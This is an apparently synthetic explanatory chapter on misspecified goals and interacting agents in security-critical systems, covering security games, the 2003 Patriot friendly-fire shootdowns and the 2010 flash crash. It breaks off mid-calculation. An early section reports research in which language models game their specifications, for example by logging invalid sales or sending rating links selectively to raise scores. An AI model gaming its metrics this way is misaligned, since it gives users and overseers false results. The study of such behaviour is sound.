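# Misspecified goals and other agents in security-critical autonomous systems

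## Wrong goals, other agents and security-critical systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal set by people and chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Air-defence batteries, trading programs and network security software are examples. The people who set the goal seldom write down everything they care about, and the system acts on what they wrote. Engineers and AI researchers have studied this problem for decades, but mostly with one system at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers were still testing AI systems in isolation, although the systems would soon interact in use. A slightly wrong goal that does little harm in isolation can do a great deal of harm when rivals look for the error or when copies of the system share it.

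This section uses six cases to show how wrong goals and other agents affect security-critical systems: Patriot missile batteries and friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, a selling program in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, data centres that disconnected from the Virginia power grid at the same time in 2024, software agents that defend a computer network, AI models playing national leaders in a nuclear crisis, and the 2026 attack by OpenAI's test agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

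### Goals, scores and the gap between them

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program, machine, person or organisation. Its *specification* is the goal, rule, score or reward that defines success for it. A *misspecified goal* is a specification that departs from what its owners want, by error or omission. For example, a bus company that judges its drivers by punctuality has given them a specification, and that goal is misspecified if a driver can stay punctual by driving past people waiting at the stops.

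The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a more precise test. It compares the true objective, r*, with the measure that stands in for it, r̃. The measure is misspecified when it does not rank the possible outcomes in the same order as r*. For example, the company prefers a bus that arrives two minutes late with its passengers to one that arrives on time and empty, but the punctuality score ranks the empty bus higher. A score that doubles every true value passes the test because it keeps the order the same.

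*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as *reward hacking* if it scores highly on the specification but the developers or users did not intend it. The paper tests models in eight settings where they could hack. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quarterly quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent can raise its average rating by sending the rating link more often to friendly customers than to angry ones. Every leading model tested, all from 2025, hacked at least some of the time in most of the settings.

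More training on the score does not stop reward hacking and may well increase it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, was associated with a 32% to 170% rise in the rate of hacking in four pairs of open models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for small models in simple text worlds, where training directly on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of safe conduct. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training. The wider sense, which includes deployed systems, suits security better because the damage occurs in deployment.

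A system is *security-critical* if its failure can endanger lives, essential services or the security of a state. Railway signalling meets this definition, unlike a music recommender. Engineers often distinguish safety (preventing a system from causing harm) from security (protecting the system from harm). The control software of a dam needs both, because either a bad rule in the software or an intruder who gains access to it can flood the valley.

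### A wrong goal, a fault and an attack

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient too much of a drug. If its dosing rule left out kidney disease, the pump correctly followed a wrong goal, and the hospital needs a better rule. If the goal was right but a worn valve released too much of the drug, the hospital needs a new valve. If an intruder altered the dose table, the hospital needs better security.

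*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, borrows a scheme from safety engineering that distinguishes these two kinds of failure. Engineers specify what a system should do, validate that the specification meets people's needs, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. Verification catches the worn valve, but only validation can expose the rule that ignores kidney disease, because the pump follows that rule correctly. Broader terms don't make this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended, and both the rule and the valve make the pump unreliable in this sense.

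An opponent can attack a system's goal in several ways. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) uses "goal co-option" for cases in which an opponent controls the computer that a system runs on and rewrites its reward, data or outputs. Sometimes an attacker can corrupt the goal without breaking in. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who infers what an attacker values from the targets the attacker picks. By picking targets that misrepresent those values, the attacker can cause the defender's own learning method to produce a false result. The defender then usually settles on a worst-case plan that requires no knowledge of the attacker, so the learning is wasted. Once a false value is in place, it has the same consequences as one specified by honest mistake.

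A nurse who can stop the pump can limit the harm, whatever its cause. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets a human correct or stop it, as a lawnmower does by shutting off when its owner lets go of the handle. Corrigibility only limits harm if someone notices the problem in time.

### One guard and two sites

An autonomous system may be in what game theorists call a *non-cooperative interaction* with other agents, in which each pursues its own goal and no agreement binds them. The agents need not be hostile; motorists choosing their routes home at rush hour are one example. The mathematician John Nash gave the idea its standard form in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which assumes that each participant acts independently and contrasts this with games in which an umpire enforces the players' agreements.

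A *best response* is the action that serves an agent best, given what the others do. If everyone else drives on the right, the best response is to drive on the right. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random.

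Suppose a guard can protect only one of two sites at a time. The guard believes that an attack would cause a loss of 4 at site A if A is unprotected, a loss of 2 at site B if B is unprotected, and no loss at a protected site. The attacker gains whatever the guard loses. If the guard protects A a fraction p of the time and B the rest, the expected loss is 4(1 − p) from an attack on A and 2p from an attack on B. These are equal when p = 2/3, so the guard protects A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, and expects to lose 4/3 whichever site is attacked. Any other split would raise the expected loss at one of the sites. If the attacker strikes A one-third of the time and B two-thirds, neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

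*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes how police forces have used this kind of reasoning to place checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and to assign air marshals to American flights. The programs model an attacker who first studies the defender's randomised plan and then picks the best response to it. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the defender's best plan is the same whether or not the attacker has studied it. So the guard's reasoning is sound, given the figures available.

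However, the table of losses that served as the guard's specification has one wrong number, since B is really worth 4 as well. With the true values, the guard would have split protection evenly. The average losses are then as follows.

| Attack | Guard's split (2/3 and 1/3) | Correct split (1/2 and 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| On A | 4/3 | 2 |
| On B | 8/3 | 2 |
| On a site picked by coin toss | 2 | 2 |
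| By an attacker who knows the plan | 8/3 | 2 |

The mistake does not change the expected damage from the coin-tosser, because the extra protection at A prevents exactly as much damage as the missing protection at B allows. An attacker who knows the plan goes to B every time and causes damage of 8/3, a third more than the correct split would have allowed and twice what the guard expected. This attacker does not need to know that the guard made a mistake. As Korzhyk and colleagues point out, someone who can observe the plan does not need to know the defender's values. The attacker can compare the two sites and choose the softer one.

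The correct split still loses 2 because there is an enemy. The wrong number adds only 2/3, for a total loss of 8/3. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that giving every agent a goal that matches its owner's wishes does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge.

If B's true worth is b, and b is more than 2, the informed attacker causes a loss of 2b/3, whereas the correct split would have held it to 4b/(4 + b). The guard therefore loses (4 + b)/6 times as much as necessary. At b = 3 that is a sixth more, even though the guard's figures rank the two sites correctly. Where chance is involved, a specification must weight the outcomes correctly as well as rank them. At b = 8 the guard loses twice as much as necessary against the informed attacker, and the coin-tosser does some extra damage too, 10/3 against 8/3. The table shows no such extra damage from the coin-tosser partly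 because of the numbers chosen.

Most real attackers fall somewhere between blind and perfectly informed. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, place both extremes on one scale. In their model, an attacker picks each target with a probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the attacker's expected gain there and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better target. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response. For the mistaken guard, an attacker with λ = 1 would strike B about 79% of the time and cause an average loss of about 2.39. Rahman and colleagues also consider it nearly impossible for the two sides to share exact knowledge of the payoffs, which is why there are separate methods for planning under uncertain stakes.

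The example simplifies the security problems it is drawn from. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the games behind deployed systems are not zero-sum, since a terrorist may value a target for its propaganda value, and that some attackers strike without any surveillance, especially where the officers are undercover. When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, an attacker who makes no mistakes may not do the most damage. In the computer networks that Rahman and colleagues simulated, a moderately confused attacker did the most damage to a defender who had planned for such an attacker.

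### Four ways in which other agents make a wrong goal worse

**They exploit the error.** The informed attacker at site B does this. It doesn't require a break-in, and it is sometimes legal. Manheim gives the example of electricity markets that set prices by a known mathematical procedure. A company that owns power plants or lines can time its maintenance so that the procedure sets prices in its favour. The American energy company Enron did this, legally by Manheim's account. The procedure worked as written, but it was vulnerable because participants could predict how it would respond.

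A *shared error* is a flaw that many agents have in common, which makes them fail at the same time. Suppose ten control programs each misread a sensor on one day in a hundred. If their errors are independent, all ten fail together about once in 10^20 days, but if they are copies of one program, they fail together on one day in a hundred. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make the second case more common, because few companies can afford to build the largest models and many seemingly different agents will run on the same few.

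Agents built separately can also share an omission. Manheim describes fishing fleets in different regions, each of which can see only its own catch. A bigger catch is a good measure of success until the total catch passes a threshold and the fish population collapses. If that threshold is 100, ten fleets can take 9 each without lasting harm, but they destroy the fishery if they take 11 each, even though each fleet's own catch is far below the limit.

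In a *feedback loop*, one agent's action triggers others that reinforce it. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Manheim cites the case, as do Hammond and colleagues. Each program set its price by applying a fixed formula to the other's price. If, for example, one seller always charged 0.99 times its rival's price to be slightly cheaper, and the other always charged 1.25 times to earn a premium, each round would multiply the price by about 1.24. A $50 book would pass $24 million after 62 rounds. Either rule would be sensible against a human competitor, but neither accounts for what a buyer would pay, and that omission matters only when the two rules are combined.

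The two programs interacted through the listed price, without ever exchanging a message. This kind of interaction is common. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) counts agents as interacting whenever they change a shared environment, and argues that nobody can predict the resulting failures by studying each agent alone.

**Other agents can join in pursuing a wrong goal and harm a third party.** A *third party* is a person or organisation affected by a system without having deployed it or agreed to its use, such as a neighbour kept awake by a faulty burglar alarm. From 2017 many German petrol stations adopted programs that adjust prices to data such as competitors' prices and the weather. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% in markets with any competition. They consider this strong evidence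 that the programs had learned to collude, at motorists' expense. The margins show that petrol became more expensive, but the explanation of how the programs caused this is an inference. It is also debatable whose goal was wrong, because a program that maximises profit gives a station owner much of what the owner wants but leaves out the public's interest in competition.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

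Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents differently, by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. The researchers trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, so that one moved right for an ambulance and the other moved left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. *Conflict* is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one without being worse for another. Examples include wars, lawsuits and exhausted fisheries. *Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants.

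Cooperating at a third party's expense is collusion, and Hammond and colleagues extend the word to agents that are "jointly misaligned", meaning their goals are compatible and wrong in the same direction. Under this taxonomy, the Amazon sellers were in conflict, since neither was likely to sell a book at $24 million. Shared errors and feedback loops are not a separate category but are listed among "risk factors", mechanisms that can lead to any of the three failures. Agents with a shared error may even coordinate perfectly while all doing the same wrong thing.

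Exploitation fits Hammond and colleagues' three categories least well. The guard and the attacker fall outside all three, because the scheme leaves out zero-sum contests. Enron and the electricity market would count as conflict, since both needed a working grid. Hammond and colleagues also set aside whether each agent has the right goal, because that question arises for single systems too. Their categories therefore describe how agents with given goals fail together, and a misspecified goal can contribute to any of these failures.

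Other papers define these terms differently. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) applies "miscoordination" to agents that each optimise an assigned metric and together produce something like a tragedy of the commons, which Hammond and colleagues would class as conflict. The choice of label matters because the remedies differ. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls miscoordination a "proper failure", in which agents miss their objectives, and considers it treatable with common standards and better error handling. It attributes conflict and collusion to what the agents are pursuing, so on this account clearer communication will not remove them. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish miscoordination from the other two, expecting it to ease as AI systems become more capable, while conflict and collusion may get worse.

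## Patriot missile batteries and friendly aircraft, Iraq 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery. Everyone involved was on the same side, so these were cases of what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination.

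The batteries did well at their main task, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. Patriots engaged all nine, and the board rated eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft. They were allowed to fire only at ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, at *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery.

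### How a battery chose its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar follows an object through the air, and the computer classifies the resulting *track* as an aircraft or as some type of missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. According to the summary, the computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an IFF signal.

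In identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1. There was also an encrypted code, Mode 4. A friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't reply, and neither does an enemy missile, so IFF alone can't distinguish them.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the operators' options. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight, but in automatic mode they have few other chances to influence a decision.

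The Army took the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews to leave automatic mode off. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war overconfident and began to rely on automatic mode.

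Standing orders also limited when a crew could fire. UPI (2003) described three levels. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the system must first positively identify an aircraft as hostile. Under "weapons hold", the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Because even the strictest level allows self-defence, the crew had grounds to fire once the computer classified a track as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery.

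### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly, and neither had tried to eject.

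The rule that produced the symbol was meant to detect anti-radiation missiles. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards a runway met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery also relied on friendly aircraft to answer its IFF signals. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF signal during the mission. Nobody had loaded the battery's Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only through a radio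 relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry suspected that this had made the codes harder to obtain.

The airmen relied on the return procedures to keep them safe. The Ministry of Defence says that they flew at the published speed and height, but that the procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriots. A separate procedure covered aircraft with a failed IFF, but it could not help a crew who did not know theirs had failed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed reports that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The British summary does not settle that point, because it covers the aircraft's speed and height but not its position.

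### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. The Defense Science Board's public summary says the aircraft fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system", but does not explain how the Patriot's computer had classified the F-16 or why the radar locked on. Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for firing.

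The pilot also had a classification rule, which was that any radar locking on to an American aircraft belonged to the enemy. Given that belief, the best response was to destroy the radar before it could guide a missile. The American pilot's missile was the only real anti-radiation missile in the three events.

Other pilots had similar encounters. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Lambeth on allied crews who tried to break a Patriot's lock by dropping chaff (strips that confuse radar), turning hard and radioing the airborne control planes. The batteries' errors were changing how friendly aircraft behaved, and an F-16 pilot's response had shown that this could endanger the batteries.

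### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby. The computer could then choose a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their carrier. According to the official summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the air defence command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The agreement between the reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

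The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, a ready launcher would fire at once. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, on the site NBC News Clone, quotes the official finding that the staff violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". The battery launched two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen them, and he tried to evade them, but they reached him in less than ten seconds.

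The rule in this case was meant to detect ballistic missiles, but according to Hawley it responded to a false track created by electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars positioned close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track, which operators called a "ghost track". The interceptor's own seeker found no missile at the track's supposed location and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft.

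### Rule, equipment, communications or trust

The Tornado shootdown is a clear example of misspecification, because the software applied its criteria correctly but the criteria did not suit Iraq. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) counts 11 engagements by American Patriots in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The rule for anti-radiation missiles therefore led to only one launch, which killed the Tornado's two allied crew members.

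The rule was also written for heavier missile attacks than Iraq launched in 2003. The Defense Science Board noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate, about 1 in 20,000, but with only nine enemy missiles to engage, those two errors made up 18% of all engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two errors would have made up about 0.2%. The board thought that largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

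A bad rule explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The false track looked like a ballistic missile, so tighter criteria might still have classified it as one. The radar measurements were wrong, and the error arose only when several radars operated near each other, so a test of one battery would not have revealed it. *Machine Failing* accepts that such ghost tracks were hard to foresee. The Tornado error was foreseeable, because operational tests had already shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training.

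According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment (IFF) and found no negligence. The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. It also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. But a power failure in the aircraft could have disabled both modes, and then the codes would not have helped.

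The problem went beyond one broken transponder. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The more often friendly aircraft fail to reply, the weaker a missing reply is as evidence that an aircraft is hostile. A rule that uses missing replies as evidence needs to account for this, so the specification was partly to blame. Better IFF would probably have saved the Tornado, but it is less clear that it would have saved the F/A-18, because a ghost track has no transponder.

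The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no wider picture of the airspace because its communications were poor. The inquiry thought that a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, even one that sent no identification signal. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness throughout the air defence system and wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". The stations that shot down the F/A-18, however, were in contact with each other, and this made them more confident in a mistaken identification.

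The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. If those are the starting odds, and a battery is 100 times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there is not, the odds after one report are still 40 to 1 against a missile. A second, independent report would bring them to 2.5 to 1 in favour. If the same interference caused both reports, the second adds no information and the odds remain 40 to 1 against. The operators near Karbala mistook a shared error for confirmation. A link to a different kind of sensor, such as an airborne radar, would have helped them more than a link to another Patriot.

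The last explanation is that the operators trusted the machine too much. The British inquiry reported that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the plane's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, which began after a general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found *automation bias*, an unwarranted reliance on automated systems. They also blamed designers who had automated everything they could and left people to monitor the rest, a job that people do badly. Hawley had warned of these problems in a paper written in 1992.

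*Machine Failing* argues that better operators would probably not have made much difference, since even experienced ones would have had little time or information to overrule the computer. It traces the problem to the development process years earlier, when the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, fixed the requirements first and let soldiers try the system only near the end, when changes were expensive. Hawley makes the same criticism and puts little blame on the crews, who did what they had been trained to do. Their training to "engage early and trust the system" was also a specification, for people instead of a computer, and it had the same flaw as the software's criteria because both suited a mass missile attack.

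These explanations overlap, and a minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado (Hansard, 2004). But some are more useful than others for preventing similar losses. Some transponders will always fail, and a crew with one minute to decide will usually follow the screen. The broad criteria therefore look like the most important error in the Tornado case, because they allowed an ordinary equipment failure to lead to a launch. The best candidates in the F/A-18 case are the radar interference and a firing mode in which an order to prepare to fire triggered a launch.

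### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

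The Army then replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It also increased oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, establishing safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control.

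A large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that must approve every shot, and Hawley accepts that such attacks call for a high level of automation. Crews need expertise to switch between operator control and automation at the right moment, and the reforms did not do enough to build it. Training did not become much longer, and the Army kept moving people on before they were proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

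Friendly fire of this kind has not ended. In December 2024, after months of Houthi anti-ship missile attacks, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy jet it had mistaken for one of those missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports the radio call "Stop shooting at us." The cause of a 2026 incident in Kuwait is disputed. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* says that most observers suspect a Kuwaiti Patriot, while anonymous sources in the *Wall Street Journal* blame a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

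### American policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on such systems is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a weapon that fires unless someone stops it can comply. Hawley was sceptical of an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defence systems. He wrote that nobody had clearly defined it and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

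The directive requires a weapon to stop or request operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. It also requires evidence from testing that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. This testing requirement is sensible because enemies will study the weapon, but it would not necessarily have exposed the faults of 2003, when no adversary was adapting. A test would have needed other Patriot radars nearby and many friendly aircraft, a few with broken transponders. The phrase "realistic conditions" can cover these circumstances, but the testers would have to think of including them.

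Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, says that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 policy, so a newer version may differ. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. Patriot crews had this monitoring role in automatic mode. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

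### The UN talks

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these weapons as ones that can select and engage targets without human intervention. This description does not require the use of AI, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode fits it.

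The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

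The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects are unpredictable, and restrictions on the rest. Patriot is designed to target missiles and aircraft, so whether the ban covered it would depend on what counts as unpredictable. In 2003, a battery that behaved predictably on a test range could behave unpredictably beside another battery. Existing humanitarian law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions, already applies to autonomous weapons, but its rules protecting civilians do not address the risk to an army's own pilots.

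## A selling program and the stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered most of that loss within half an hour. According to UC Santa Cruz (2016), the "flash crash" temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins with a large sell order that a mutual fund company had given to a program that ignored the price. Unlike the Patriot crews and pilots in Iraq, the thousands of agents in this market traded anonymously, each for its own profit.

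### The order

A New York Times article reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010) names the company as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The company owned a large portfolio of shares and decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself in case prices fell further. An E-mini contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a seller gains when the index falls.

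An investor who offers 75,000 contracts at once will run out of buyers, so large investors feed such orders into the market gradually. Waddell & Reed used a program from Barclays Capital and chose the settings itself. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next.

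This rule uses volume as a measure of how much the market can absorb. That is usually reasonable, because a busy market tends to have more buyers. But volume also includes contracts that traders pass to each other without intending to keep them. The company presumably wanted to sell at a fair price, but its specification did not include that goal.

The same company had made an equally large sale within the previous year. It combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, whereas on 6 May it sold the whole order in 20 minutes.

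The market was also weaker than usual. By 2:30 pm New York time, worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Waiting offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

### From 2:32 to 3:00 pm

The program began selling at 2:32. The first buyers included *high-frequency traders*, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the program, and the E-mini fell by about 3%.

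Other traders spread the fall to the stock market. *Arbitrageurs*, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. SPY also fell by about 3%.

By 2:45 few buyers wanted to keep the contracts, and the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. CFTC and SEC call this a "hot potato" effect. The E-mini dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, and offers to buy were down to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the Senate that in the last moments of the decline the price fell 12.75 index points in about half a second on sales of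 1,100 contracts, on a day when 5.7 million changed hands (Duffy, 2010).

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange, called Stop Logic, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how it works. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can set off the next. Stop Logic pauses trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

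The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, at an average of roughly 2,600 a minute. Just after the price hit bottom, it sped up to roughly 7,000 a minute because volume was still very high, and it had sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51.

Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, testified that the Dow, already down 3.9%, lost another 573 points in the five minutes after 2:42 p.m. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. The systems stopped at about the same time, much as data centres in Virginia disconnected from the power grid together in 2024. Each firm had good reason to pause and check whether its data were wrong or some disaster had occurred, but together they left the market with few buyers.

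Some orders to sell "at the market", meaning at whatever price was available, then met only *stub quotes*. These were token offers, as low as one cent, from firms that had to quote a price but did not want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. However, over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

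### How volume can feed on itself

The program's own sales counted toward the volume it measured. If high-frequency traders resold the contracts, each sale was counted several times and caused the program to sell more. A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback could become.

Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons unrelated to the program. Traders also resell each contract from the program k times within the minute, so each sale adds 1 + k contracts to the volume. In the following minute, the program responds to that sale with 0.09(1 + k) further sales. If the program sells s contracts a minute, its sales are steady when

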